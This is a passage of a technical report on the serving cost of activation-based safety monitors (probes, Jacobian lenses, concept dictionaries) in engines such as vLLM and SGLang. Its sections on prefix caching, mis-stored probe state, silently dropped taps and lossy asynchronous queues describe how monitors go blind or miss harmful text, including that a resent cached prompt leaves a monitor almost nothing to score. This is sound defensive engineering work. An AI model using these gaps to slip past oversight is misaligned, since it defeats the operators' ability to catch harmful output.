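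A request's row in the batch can change at every step, so Khatri's library, Undercurrent, rebuilds the mapping at each step from the scheduler's records. These records list the requests in row order, with the number of tokens already processed and the number scheduled for the current step.

Suppose a pass contains one token from each of two decoding requests and a 512-token chunk of a third request's prompt that starts at position 2,048. Rows 0 and 1 belong to the first two requests, and rows 2 to 513 belong to the third, so row 100 contains position 2,146 of the third request. The library works out this mapping once per step and uses it at every layer, so this should take little time.

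A CUDA graph's list of operations is fixed, but the data in its buffers can change with the batch. Blum and colleagues therefore keep a table at a fixed address, with one bit for each combination of request and monitoring program. The engine fills in the table before each step, and each program's kernel reads it to determine which rows to process. The dummy rows that pad a batch must be masked in a similar way, because they don't correspond to any request.

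A probe that uses a moving average has to store this state between steps, and storing it incorrectly is more serious than slowing the server. If the server stores it by row number, one user's average can end up in another user's score. Zhang and colleagues tested this by storing the state by row and not resetting it when a new request arrived. This changed 904 of the 1,704 decisions made by a monitor that checked every token. The server released 878 replies to harmful test prompts that the same monitor refused when the state was stored correctly.

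A monitor can also stop running without anyone noticing, for example if the engine replays a graph recorded without the tap. Zhang and colleagues detect this by having the tap write the current step number next to the activations. If the number isn't the expected one, the server returns a refusal. In 384 tests in which they removed the tap from a running server, the server refused every time.

### Inline and asynchronous probes

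An inline probe runs as part of generation and can stop a request. An asynchronous probe scores a copy of the activation while the model keeps generating, so its score may not be ready before the next token. Undercurrent, released in November 2026, supports both and runs the probes on the CPU.

Khatri estimates the time that inline probes add to a decode step as

added time ≈ sum over all inline probes of m × (t_c + t_p),

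where m is the number of activations the probe reads in that step, t_c is the time to pick out one activation and copy it to the CPU, and t_p is the time to score it. The size of the model doesn't appear in the formula, so the same probe takes up a larger share of a faster step.

Khatri measured overhead on GPT-2 running on a laptop CPU. A small MLP probe took about 160 µs per activation, and eight probes added 1.28 ms to a step of about 47 ms, or 2.7%. The effect on overall throughput was too small to distinguish from random variation. Khatri reports no overhead figures for GPUs.

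The same probe could slow a GPU server much more. If the server's CPU also needed 160 µs per activation and processed the rows one at a time, a single MLP probe would add 5.1 ms for 32 requests. That would make the decode step in the running example about 50% longer, even without the copies. If the MLP probe with 512 hidden units from the earlier table ran on the GPU in two kernels, it would take roughly 4 to 11 µs for the whole batch. Undercurrent also needs eager mode on vLLM, and the formula doesn't include that slowdown.

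An operator can set a timeout for an inline probe, after which the server either continues without a verdict or stops the request. But vLLM advances all the requests in a batch together, so waiting for one user's probe delays everyone in the batch. A 250 ms timeout, as in one of Khatri's example configurations, could delay all 32 users for as long as 26 normal steps take. Khatri recommends against such timed waits when a vLLM server handles several requests at once.

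Stopping a request also takes time. According to Khatri, vLLM usually generates one extra token after an alarm, but it can generate a few under heavy load. If vLLM's engine runs in a separate process, the verdict can be delayed by up to one more step.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this delay by making the decision on the GPU. Their monitor runs after the model's layers but before the server picks the next token, and it can force that token to end the reply. The server they tested also held back the whole reply until generation had finished, so a refusal could replace all of it. That wouldn't suit a chatbot that streams its answers. A streaming server would need to hold each token only until the monitor had checked it, but it couldn't take back tokens the user had already seen.

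Asynchronous probes avoid these waits, but they can fall behind. Undercurrent gives each probe a queue for every request, with room for 32 activations by default. The operator can set a full queue to discard the oldest activation, discard the newest, or make the model wait. Khatri tested these options with a deliberately slow probe that took 100 ms per activation, about twice as long as a decode step. Discarding activations did not affect generation speed, but the probe processed only about half of them. Making the model wait preserved all of them but cut throughput by 53%.

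A probe looking for a short harmful passage could miss it altogether if it loses half the tokens. Queues are safer for collecting statistics or for monitors that can tolerate gaps. When the probe is small enough to run on the GPU, the server can check every token without using a queue or waiting for the CPU.

The main obstacle is engineering, because taps rely on parts of the serving engine that change between versions. Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib on vLLM 0.17, Zhang and colleagues' system supports 0.19, and Undercurrent requires 0.28. Zhang and colleagues' system also doesn't support speculative decoding or models split across several GPUs. Turning off speculative decoding to use it could slow the server far more than the probe itself does.

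## How do the KV cache, prefix reuse and prompt processing affect a monitor?

A monitor's weights and buffers take up GPU memory that could otherwise hold KV caches. This can shrink the batch and reduce throughput, even if no decode step gets slower. Reusing the KV cache from an earlier prompt also limits what a monitor can read, because the model skips the cached tokens and doesn't produce their activations.

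### Memory taken from the KV cache

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PipeMax*, a paper on serving models with limited GPU memory, give a formula for how many tokens of cache fit beside a model. On a single GPU, with a monitor added, it becomes

cached tokens = (M − W − P) ÷ T,

where M is the GPU's memory, W the model's weights, P the monitor's weights and buffers, and T the cache per token. In the running example T is 131,072 bytes, so each gigabyte of monitor displaces about 7,600 tokens.

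| Monitor | Memory | Cached tokens displaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probes on all 32 layers | 262 KB | 2 |
| 1,000 concepts on five layers | 41 MB | 313 |
| J matrices for all 32 layers | 1.07 GB | 8,192 |
| Precomputed W_U J for all 32 layers | 34 GB | about 256,000 |

The precomputed lens matrices reduce the largest batch from 119 requests of 4,096 tokens to 56. Excluding the time to read the matrices, a full batch then takes 13.5 ms per step instead of 23.6, because the GPU reads fewer caches. But throughput falls by 18%, from 5,050 to 4,160 tokens per second. An operator who watched only TPOT would see an improvement while new requests waited longer in the queue. Reading the matrices at every step adds 10 ms and lowers throughput to about 2,400 tokens per second.

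Smaller monitors reduce throughput only slightly. When KV caches fill the memory, reading them takes four fifths of each decoding step. A monitor that uses some of the cache space shrinks the batch, but the step also gets shorter because there is less cache to read. The J matrices take up 1.7% of the cache space but reduce throughput by only 0.3%.

The loss is larger when the model nearly fills the GPU. A model with 32 billion weights in bf16 leaves about 16 GB free on an 80 GB H100. A 1 GB monitor then takes up 6% of the cache space and reduces throughput by about 5%, roughly 15 times the loss in the running example. Export buffers also use GPU memory. Yu and colleagues reached at most 98% of the normal maximum batch size with DMI-Lib's buffer in place.

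None of this affects throughput directly if the server has too few requests to fill its memory. But engines use spare memory to keep the caches of finished requests, so a large monitor leaves less room for reuse.

### Tokens the model never recomputes

Many prompts start with text the server has already processed, such as a system prompt, a shared document or the earlier turns of a conversation. A token's keys and values depend only on the text up to that token, as *PrefixChain* (2026) explains, so the server can reuse them whenever a new prompt starts with the same text, which is called prefix caching.

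vLLM divides each prompt into blocks. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how it identifies a block by a hash of its tokens and of everything before them. According to *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), a block holds 16 tokens by default, and the engine discards the least recently used blocks first. SGLang instead keeps a tree of token sequences and looks up the longest match before prefill, as LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026) describes.

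Prefix reuse is common in agents, which send their whole history back to the model at every step. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington collection of coding-agent traces, covers 665,453 steps by Claude and Codex agents. The prefix cache supplied 95.6% of their prompt tokens. The rate was 97.8% for steps after a tool result and 83.2% for steps after a user's message, because the server may discard the cache while the user is thinking.

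A probe that reads the prompt gets activations only for the tokens the model computes. Even when the whole prompt is in the cache, the engine recomputes the last token, because it needs that token's final activation to predict the next one. *ProbeX* reports that a probe on the last prompt token was unaffected, with a cosine similarity of 0.99997, presumably against the activation from an uncached run. Monitors that read tokens inside the prompt were 94.4% blind on a workload with shared prefixes, which appears to mean that 94.4% of the tokens came from the cache. That figure would differ with other traffic, and it doesn't measure how many attacks got through.

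An SGLang user independently encountered the same behaviour. In a comment on the pull request *fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect* (2025), the user reported that sending QwQ-32B the same prompt repeatedly produced hidden states for only one token.

The missing tokens may be harmless if they belong to the operator's own system prompt. Conversations are a bigger concern, because a request spread over several turns is mostly in the cache by the time the last turn arrives. Repeated prompts are also a concern. Suppose a server refuses a prompt based on the monitor's highest score in it. If the user resends the prompt while it is still cached, the monitor has almost nothing left to score. A probe can also fail silently. Khatri's library assigns each row to the correct position, but a probe set to read token 5 would never run if token 5 came from the cache.

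The general fix is to turn off prefix caching and recompute every prompt in full, which cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2 in *ProbeX*. Without a cache that had a 94.4% hit rate, the model has to process 18 times as many prompt tokens, but decoding takes the same time either way, which probably explains why the loss wasn't greater. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the throughput gain from prefix caching ranged from nothing to more than five times, depending on how much of the text repeated.

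The same source also found that turning on prefix caching changed the generated text for 30–52% of prompts, contrary to vLLM's statement that it leaves outputs unchanged. Small rounding differences can cause this by changing one token, which alters everything after it. Based on the cosine similarity in *ProbeX*, these rounding differences should rarely affect a last-token probe's decision unless its score is already close to the threshold.

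Recomputing only some requests takes much less compute. vLLM's *prefix caching* page describes a setting that makes a single request ignore the cache. vLLM turns this setting on automatically when users ask for the probabilities of their prompt tokens, which have to be recomputed for the same reason. If full recomputation multiplies the average request's compute by 2.2, recomputing a random 5% of requests adds about 6% to the total.

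### What a pooled monitor has to remember

A monitor that combines scores from many tokens doesn't need to keep the activations once it has scored them. It can compute an average from a running sum and a count, or a maximum from the highest score so far.

MultiMax, a probe design from Kramár and colleagues, needs one number per head. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, write its score as

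score = sum over heads h of (maximum over tokens j of v_h·φ(x_j)),

where x_j is the activation of token j, φ is a small neural network and v_h is a learned vector for each head. When a new token arrives, the monitor computes ten new values for a ten-head probe and keeps whichever is larger for each head. In four-byte numbers, that is 40 bytes per request.

An attention-style probe takes a weighted average, in which a softmax decides how much each token counts. Suppose a token gets the weight e^a, where a = q·x for a learned vector q, and the value u = v·x. The monitor keeps the highest a so far (m), the sum of the weights (S) and the weighted sum of the values (N). For each new token it sets

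m′ = max(m, a),
S′ = S·e^(m − m′) + e^(a − m′),
N′ = N·e^(m − m′) + u·e^(a − m′),

and the pooled score is N′ ÷ S′. Subtracting the maximum only prevents the exponentials from overflowing. Each head therefore needs three numbers, however long the text.

The model must keep the keys and values of all old tokens because each new token brings a new query, which may weight the old tokens differently. A probe's query q stays the same after training, so each token's contribution is final once the probe has scored it, and the probe doesn't need to keep old tokens' activations. A request with 4,096 tokens has a 537 MB KV cache, while ten attention-style probe heads need 120 bytes. Even a probe that averages whole activations before classifying them needs only 16 KB in four-byte numbers, an eighth of the KV cache for a single token.

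### Storing the monitor's work with the prefix

Since this state is so small, a server could save it with the cached prefix and load it when another request reuses that prefix. It could also save individual scores, or the activations themselves. For the running example:

| Stored with the cached prefix | Bytes per token | Share of KV cache | If the operator retrains the probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
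| Activations at one layer | 8,192 | 6.3% | Still usable |
| One probe's scores | 4 | 0.003% | Obsolete |
| Ten running maxima, saved every 16 tokens | 2.5 | 0.002% | Obsolete |

Individual scores are easier to reuse than pooled state. If a new prompt shares only the first 1,000 tokens of a 3,000-token prefix, the server can reuse the first 1,000 scores. It can't recover the maximum over those 1,000 tokens from a running maximum over all 3,000. PyTorch describes the same problem in Mamba-style models, which replace the KV cache with a state they overwrite at each token. SGLang can reuse a prefix in those models only up to a point where it saved the state. A monitor can save its state at the end of every block because the state takes few bytes.

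No published work appears to have tested stored scores or pooled state for a safety monitor, but working systems already store activations this way for other purposes. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching in Omni Models* describes such a system for models that run in several stages, where the later stages need activations for the whole prompt. The system keeps these activations in CPU memory under the same block numbers as the KV cache. In the documentation's example, a prompt that begins "The quick brown fox" shares a four-token block with an earlier prompt. The engine computes activations only for the new tokens, fetches the stored ones for the first four, and joins the two sets.

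Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that vLLM's export feature keeps activations on the GPU by writing them into the KV cache of a dummy draft model, so the engine's ordinary memory management handles prefix reuse and long prompts. Activations from four layers of Qwen3-8B take up 268 MB for an 8,000-token sequence, which leaves less cache space for real requests.

Stored activations can also go missing. The store described in LMCache's *Hidden states* documentation deletes activations when it deletes the matching keys and values, and a lookup stops at the first chunk missing either one. A monitor using such a store would need the model to recompute the prompt from that point. Otherwise, it would still miss some of the prompt's activations, though fewer than without the store.

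*Prefix Probing* (2025) detects harmful content without needing the prompt's activations. It appends several short suffixes to the prompt and runs the model only on those suffixes, which attend to the whole prompt through the KV cache. The added work grows with the number and length of the suffixes and hardly depends on the length of the prompt.

### Reading the prompt during prefill

During prefill, the GPU has little spare arithmetic capacity for a wide readout. A lens applied to every token of a 4,096-token prompt uses W_U 4,096 times each time it loads the matrix from memory, far above the ridge point of 295.

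In the running example, prefill for this prompt takes at least 62 ms, with 58 ms for the weight multiplies and 4 ms for attention arithmetic. The model itself needs to unembed only the last token. The stacked Jacobian lens reads W_U once for all its layers. The table compares the time the lens adds to prefill with the time it adds to a decode step for one request.

| Monitor | Added to a decode step | Added to prefill, 4,096 tokens |
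| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 concepts on five layers | 0.012 ms (0.3%) | 0.17 ms (0.3%) |
| Full vocabulary, one layer | 0.32 ms (7%) | 4.5 ms (7%) |
| Full vocabulary, five layers | 0.36 ms (8%) | 22 ms (36%) |
| Full vocabulary, all 32 layers | 0.63 ms (14%) | 144 ms (231%) |

The prefill percentages are the lens's share of the arithmetic. Stacking the layers no longer helps, because the multiply by W_U is compute-bound even for one layer. The user waits longer for the first token, with the all-layer lens raising TTFT from 62 to 206 ms before any queueing.

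A full-vocabulary readout of 4,096 tokens also produces 1.05 GB of scores per layer, so the server has to process the prompt in pieces or keep only the highest scores. Reading only the last prompt token avoids both problems and adds just 0.63 ms across all 32 layers, about 1% of prefill time.

A linear probe remains negligible. Its arithmetic takes well under a microsecond, and reading 4,096 activations from memory takes about 10 µs.

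### Chunked prefill and separate servers

When an engine processes chunks of a long prompt alongside other users' decode tokens, a monitor on the prompt can slow the replies those users are already receiving. For example, a step that decodes 32 requests, each with 4,096 tokens of context, and processes a 512-token prompt chunk takes about 13.3 ms. Running a five-layer lens on only the 32 generated tokens adds 0.36 ms (3%) to every user's wait for the next token. Running it on all 544 tokens adds 3.0 ms (22%).

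The monitor also has to carry its state from one chunk to the next and wait until the last chunk to report a result. Khatri's library keeps a separate probe instance for each request and delivers activations in token order. If the engine drops a request's cache to free memory and later recomputes the prompt, a running sum will count those tokens twice unless the server resets it, though a running maximum won't change.

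If a service runs prefill and decode on separate GPUs, running a wide lens on prompts uses compute time on the prefill GPUs, while running it on replies mostly uses memory bandwidth on the decode GPUs. An operator who wants to monitor both prompts and replies has to load the monitor's weights on both sets of GPUs.

The decode server never computes the prompt's activations, so if a monitor's score covers the whole conversation, the prefill server must send the monitor's pooled state along with the KV cache. Engines already transfer similar data. LMSYS (2026) describes a deployment of Qwen3.8 on SGLang that sends the draft model's KV cache and hidden states with the main cache, so that speculative decoding can continue on the decode server. Forty bytes of monitor state would be negligible in a 537 MB transfer.

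### Speculative decoding and rejected tokens

When speculative decoding drafts four tokens, each request contributes five rows to the step instead of one. A concept dictionary on 32 requests takes no longer than before, because 160 rows are fewer than the 295 at which arithmetic, rather than memory reads, starts to limit its speed. The stacked all-layer lens takes 5.8 ms instead of 1.4 ms, so it lengthens the step by 60% instead of 15%.

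Much of that work goes to tokens the user never receives. The forum thread *Can speculative decoding and prefix caching take effect simultaneously?* contains a log from a vLLM server that drafted four tokens at a time. Its draft acceptance rate was 67.5%, but rejecting one token also discards the drafted tokens after it. The server produced only 53% of the tokens it would have produced if every drafted token had been accepted, so about 47% of the rows belonged to discarded drafts.

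These rows can corrupt a monitor's state. If the draft model proposes a harmful word and the main model rejects it, a running maximum still includes that word's score, which may trigger an alarm about text that never appeared. The server should therefore hold the five scores until the check is complete and add only those for accepted tokens. Holding the scores takes 20 bytes per request for a single probe. By waiting, the server can also examine every accepted token before sending any of them.

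### Speculative Probing

*Speculative Probing*, published in August 2026, uses a model's draft head as a classifier. Many recent models come with one. In Qwen3.5 it is a single transformer layer trained with the model. At each position it combines the model's last-layer activation with the embedding of the next token, attends to earlier positions through its own KV cache, and predicts the token after that.

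To classify a text, the method runs the head once more at the end, with a learned vector in place of the next token's embedding. A second learned vector turns the head's output into a score. Training changes only these two vectors, which contain 8,192 numbers in total at a width of 4,096. The head can also run several times in a row, with a new learned vector each time.

The classifier runs only after the main model has checked the draft, so it never reads rejected tokens. It discards its own cache entries so that they can't affect later drafts. It should also work with prefix caching if the engine stores the draft head's keys and values with the prefix, though the paper doesn't test this.

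Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 and MiniCPM4.1-8B on four tasks. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3.5-27B with one run of the head, compared with a small neural network on the last token, MultiMax on a middle layer, and GPT-5.4-mini prompted without task-specific training.

| Task | Last-token probe | MultiMax | Speculative Probing | GPT-5.4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
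| User contradicts the system prompt | 81.7% | 93.5% | 91.3% | 80.3% |
| Reasoning repeats itself | 88.5% | 89.5% | 90.5% | 51.5% |
| Reasoning explores several approaches | 74.5% | 81.5% | 85.0% | 53.0% |
| Unsafe prompt, multilingual | 75.0% | 77.8% | 76.2% | 78.1% |

The two reasoning tasks had only 200 test examples each, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The paper reports that the method matched or beat MultiMax in eight of the 16 combinations of model and task. That count uses the best of three settings for the number of runs. With a single run, the method was ahead in six.

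Results were weaker on MiniCPM4.1-8B, whose draft head was added after training. Speculative Probing reached 66.5% there at recognising reasoning that explores several approaches, below the last-token probe's 68.0% and well below MultiMax's 78.5%. But on a dataset that the Qwen3.5-9B safety probes had not been trained on, MultiMax fell from 80.5% to 69.0%, while Speculative Probing with two runs held at 79.0%.

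The paper describes the overhead as negligible, and as under 1% for each additional task, but reports no latency measurements. For a model shaped like the running example, a draft head made of one ordinary layer and a projection has about 250 million weights. Reading them once takes 0.15 ms, or 3% of a decode step for one request, and running the head five times in a row takes 16%. Additional tasks can share each read, so the figure of under 1% is plausible for them. The first task could also share a read if the engine processed it in the same pass as a draft token.

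The paper also ranks MultiMax as needing more computation, but the ranking depends on how often the operator wants a verdict. Speculative Probing needs about a third as many multiplications as MultiMax for one verdict on a 2,048-token prompt. If the operator wants a new verdict after every generated token, however, MultiMax only has to update its running maxima, which takes about 0.4 million multiplications, while Speculative Probing has to run its draft head again, which takes 250 million.

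## What does fitting a monitor cost, compared with running it?

An operator fits a monitor once, before running it on every token or prompt. Fitting uses finished text, so the GPU can process a thousand or more tokens each time it reads the weights. This makes fitting largely compute-bound, and the number of FLOPs predicts its time well. FLOPs predict a monitor's time badly during decode, because that time goes mostly to reading bytes and launching kernels.

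Fitting a Jacobian lens for the running example takes about six hours on one H100. Running a dictionary of 1,000 concepts made from that lens adds up to the same GPU time over about 200 days of decoding on one GPU, or one day on 200 GPUs.

### How to fit a Jacobian lens

For each layer, the lens has a matrix J whose row i holds the average effect of that layer's activations on coordinate i of the final residual stream.

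Backpropagation starts from an output and works out how much everything before it contributed, so a single pass covers every layer. According to the pseudocode in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the procedure for each prompt is:

1. Run the prompt through the model and keep the activations.
2. Set the gradient to 1 at coordinate i of the final residual stream, at every position, and to 0 everywhere else.
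3. Run one backward pass. At each layer and position, it returns the effect of that activation on coordinate i, summed over the current and later positions.
4. Average over positions to get row i of every layer's J.
5. Repeat for the other coordinates.

The final J is the average over prompts. Fitting needs no labels, but it takes one backward pass per coordinate, or 4,096 per prompt in the running example. The Anthropic researchers used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they started the backward passes from the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

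A single 128-token sequence would give an arithmetic intensity of about 128, below the H100's ridge point of 295. The fitting code can exceed the ridge point by copying the prompt several times and processing a different coordinate in each copy. With eight copies, 1,024 tokens share each read of the weights.

The backward pass doesn't compute gradients for the weights, which stay fixed, so it takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. The total is therefore roughly

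fitting FLOPs = 2 × N × T × d × n,

where N is the number of weights, T the tokens per prompt, d the model's width and n the number of prompts. With 8 billion weights and 1,000 prompts, this gives about 8 × 10^18 FLOPs, or six hours at 400 TFLOP/s, which is 40% of the H100's peak. The pass actually skips the unembedding and the input lookup table, which brings the estimate closer to five hours, but six leaves some room for overhead.

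### Measured fitting times

The engineer who timed lens readouts on GPT-2-medium also timed the fit on the same L4 GPU. Processing eight coordinates at a time, the fit took 22.4 seconds per prompt and ran at 12% of the GPU's peak. A fit on 100 prompts took about 40 minutes. The engineer calculated that 1,000 prompts would take 8.2 × 10^16 FLOPs and about 6.7 hours.

The time was within 5% of what the engineer's FLOP-based model predicted. The low utilisation still matters for planning, because at 12% of peak the fit for the running example would take about 17 hours instead of five or six.

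The formula in the engineer's write-up has the same form as the one above, but it defines N as an overhead constant of about 0.95. With that value, fitting on 1,000 prompts would take 250 million FLOPs, less than GPT-2-medium uses to process one token, so N must be the number of weights. Setting N to the 302 million weights in the model's layers gives 7.9 × 10^16 FLOPs, within 4% of the reported total. The 0.95 probably comes from the measured ratio of backward to forward FLOPs, which has the same value. The backward pass still took 1.3 times as long as the forward pass because its kernels were less efficient.

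To estimate the sampling error, the engineer fitted the lens on two separate sets of prompts and compared the results. The error fell as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. It was also about four times larger at layer 4 than at layer 20. Earlier layers take longer per prompt too, since the backward pass has to go through more layers to reach them. The engineer's measurements suggest

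fitting time = (c ÷ ε)² × (d ÷ 8) × (5 ms + 9 ms × layers crossed),

where ε is the error the operator will accept and c is the layer's noise level. Reaching the same error at layer 4 as at layer 20 takes 16 times as many prompts and 4.5 times as long for each, or about 72 times as much GPU time. Once the pass reaches layer 4, though, the matrices for all the later layers add almost nothing. An operator who skips the first third of the layers, where readouts are mostly noise anyway, saves about a third of the time per prompt.

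On GPT-2-medium, the fitted lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J fixed this without refitting, and at layer 12 the corrected lens scored 0.294 against the logit lens's 0.275. But next-token prediction may be the wrong test. The Anthropic researchers found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, but the best at revealing the intermediate concepts a model used to reach its answer.

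*Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* comes from a much larger fit, on Inkling, a frontier-scale mixture-of-experts model with about 950 billion weights and a width of 6,144. Each prompt took about 526 seconds on a server with eight H200 GPUs. Two such servers processed 125 prompts each in 18.6 hours, using about 300 GPU-hours in total. The final lens is a weighted average of the two halves, so operators can split a fit across as many machines as they like.

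### Using fewer backward passes

Most operators probably don't need 1,000 prompts. In the Anthropic researchers' tests, the Jacobian lens beat the logit and tuned lenses when fitted on as few as ten prompts, and more prompts improved it modestly. The documentation for *jacobian-lens*, their reference code, describes a fit on about 100 prompts as usable. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, concludes that a ten-prompt fit is feasible even on frontier models. At the measured rate, ten prompts on Inkling would take about 12 GPU-hours. In the running example, 100 prompts take 36 minutes and ten take less than four.

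*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) explains another approach, which uses random projections. The program injects a random vector c, whose coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution, instead of setting a single coordinate to 1. The backward pass returns g = Jᵀc. The average of the product g cᵀ over many random vectors is Jᵀ, because c cᵀ averages to the identity matrix. Each pass therefore gives a very noisy estimate of the whole matrix instead of one exact row.

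The Llama-3.1-8B lens in *jspace-lenses* comes from such an estimator, with 32 projections and 1,000 prompts. If each prompt had 32 backward passes, the fit used 1/128 as many passes as the exact method and would take under three minutes at 400 TFLOP/s. With K independent random vectors and a model of width d, the relative error from the randomness alone is at least √((d + 1) ÷ K). For 32,000 vectors and a width of 4,096, this lower bound is 36%. The program also has to draw new vectors for each prompt, because reusing the same 32 would limit the matrix to rank 32.

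An exact fit on eight prompts takes about as many backward passes and has none of this noise, but it averages over far fewer texts. It could easily be the better choice, given how well ten prompts worked for the Anthropic researchers. The *jspace-lenses* files don't include a comparison of the two.

For a concept dictionary, the operator doesn't need to compute the full matrix J. Injecting u, a token's row of the unembedding matrix, returns Jᵀu, the vector the dictionary stores for that token. A dictionary of 1,000 concepts therefore takes 1,000 backward passes per prompt instead of 4,096. With 100 concepts and 100 prompts, the fit takes about a minute in the running example.

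### Fitting probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe needs labelled examples, but only one forward pass over each. Suppose an operator has 10,000 labelled conversations of 1,000 tokens. Processing them with Llama-3.1-8B takes 1.5 × 10^17 FLOPs, or about six minutes at 400 TFLOP/s. If the probe reads layer 16, the forward pass can stop there, which halves the time. Training the probe itself takes negligible compute. Collecting and checking the labels is probably the larger expense.

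If the operator wants to train the monitor on the model's own replies and has none stored, the model first has to generate them. In the running example, decoding 10,000 replies of 200 tokens takes about ten minutes, which is longer than it takes to process five times as many tokens in prefill.

Storage grows with the number of layers a probe reads, and some probes, such as those Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained, read many. Activations for all 10 million tokens take up 82 GB at one layer and 2.6 TB at all 32. Kramár and colleagues recommend keeping activations on disk when training single-layer probes, which let them train on small TPU setups instead of the much larger ones needed to run Gemini. Their training activations for long conversations didn't all fit in TPU memory at once, so they spread them over smaller batches. This and related changes raised hardware utilisation about fivefold.

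Sparse autoencoders need far more activations than probes do. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting them from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights. The activations for 3 billion tokens took up about 33 TB after compression. Ten servers, each with eight GPUs and processing 14,000 tokens per second, collected them in six hours, or about 480 GPU-hours. A simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week.

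Goodfire ran the model only on existing text, so it needed prefill but not decode. It left out CUDA graphs to keep the code simple, since prefill didn't need them. Running without them can nearly triple the time per token for a live probe, but it matters much less when each kernel processes thousands of tokens. Goodfire used a GPU buffer and a separate CPU thread to keep copying from delaying the model, much as DMI-Lib does.

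For the running example, processing 3 billion tokens would take 31 hours on one H100, and storing their activations would take 25 TB before compression. Training an autoencoder with 65,536 features on those activations adds roughly seven hours. However, Goodfire says smaller models require tens of millions of tokens, and processing 50 million would take half an hour.

### When running costs overtake fitting costs

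A concept dictionary with 1,000 concepts on five layers adds 12 µs to a 9.6 ms decode step, about 0.125% of the server's time. At that rate, the server would have to decode for 4,800 hours, or 200 days, before running the dictionary had taken as much time as the six-hour fit.

The next table repeats the calculation for other monitors, with 32 requests of 4,096 tokens on one GPU that decodes continuously. The linear probe's time is the time of one kernel launch, while the other rows leave out launches. The autoencoder computes its features but doesn't reconstruct the activation.

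| Monitor | One-off fit | Added per decode step | Running cost equals the fit after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, 10 million training tokens | 6 minutes | 1.3 µs | 32 days |
| 1,000 concepts on five layers, 1,000 prompts | 6 hours | 12 µs | 200 days |
| The same dictionary, 100 prompts | 36 minutes | 12 µs | 20 days |
| Sparse autoencoder, 3 billion training tokens | 38 hours | 160 µs | 97 days |
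| Full vocabulary, five layers, stacked | 6 hours | 0.36 ms | 7 days |
| Full vocabulary, all 32 layers, stacked | 6 hours | 1.4 ms | 2 days |

Each fitting time falls in proportion to the number of GPUs. With 200 GPUs, even the dictionary takes only a day to fit, so a large service should focus mainly on the compute needed to run the monitor. A researcher with one GPU who refits the lens for every new checkpoint may use more GPU time for fitting than for running it.

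Counting only FLOPs would put the first dictionary's break-even at about 700 days, because that count leaves out the time to load vectors. With loading time included, five launches at 1.3 µs each would shorten the break-even from 200 days to about 130.

Some methods avoid most of the fitting by doing more computation at each reading. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) interprets an activation by running it through the model's remaining layers, after a calibration that takes about one forward pass over some text. It calculates that a Jacobian lens takes less total compute only after about P × d ÷ (L + 1) sequences, where P is the number of prompts used for fitting and L the number of layers. In its tests, fitting the lens took 18 and 44 times as long as calibrating the new method and using it to read all the test sequences. For the running example, the formula gives 124,000 sequences. That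 is a lot for an interpretability study, but a busy server generates that much text in 80 minutes if each sequence has 128 tokens.

### When the model changes

A monitor fitted to one set of weights may fail on another. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested the same probes after 12 kinds of update. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop.

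Only 1.9% of the probes tested on quantised models had a big drop. The figure rose to 43% after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, and 54% with QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantised model. About one in seven probes fell below an AUROC of 0.70 after fine-tuning. Across all updates, probes for private information had a big drop 57% of the time, compared with 8% for probes that separated harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar.

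Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there, but in a different direction. Duan's repair therefore runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that maps the new activations onto the old ones. The old probe then computes w·(A h). All 111 cases that needed repair met Duan's criterion of recovering half the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70, and the privacy and harmfulness probes returned almost to their original scores.

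The repair needs no new labels, just a forward pass over the prompts in each model. It doesn't have to slow the server either. Since w·(A h) equals (Aᵀw)·h, the operator can store Aᵀw as the new probe vector and discard A.

Moving a probe to a completely different model is harder, because the new model's activations may have a different width. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example texts. A probe trained on these angles works on any model that has processed the same examples. Moving the probe to a new model lowered AUROC from 94.9% to 86.4% on one safety dataset, from 87.5% to 83.6% on another, and from 89.1% to 72.5% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

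This method reduces the work of fitting a monitor but increases the time it takes to run. Each comparison uses activations from all the layers, and the safety probes had 600 example texts. For Llama-3.1-8B in bf16, the stored examples occupy 157 MB, which an H100 takes 47 µs to read at each decode step. That is about four times as long as it takes to read the concept dictionary. Retraining an ordinary probe for the new model would avoid this extra read time, if the operator still has the labelled examples.

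A lens has no labels to reuse, but it may not need refitting after every small update to the model. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* compares lenses from 24 checkpoints. Two lenses fitted to the same checkpoint with different sets of 25 prompts had a similarity of 0.987. Late in training, lenses from checkpoints 1,814 steps apart had a similarity of 0.9735, only about twice as far below 1 as when just the prompts changed. The comparison covers one layer of one model and doesn't test fine-tuning.

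Mistakes in a refit are also easy to miss. The developer of the Olmo lenses found that reading the activation before a layer instead of after it still produced sensible-looking readouts and a 0.96 match with a published lens.

### Quantisation and small numerical changes

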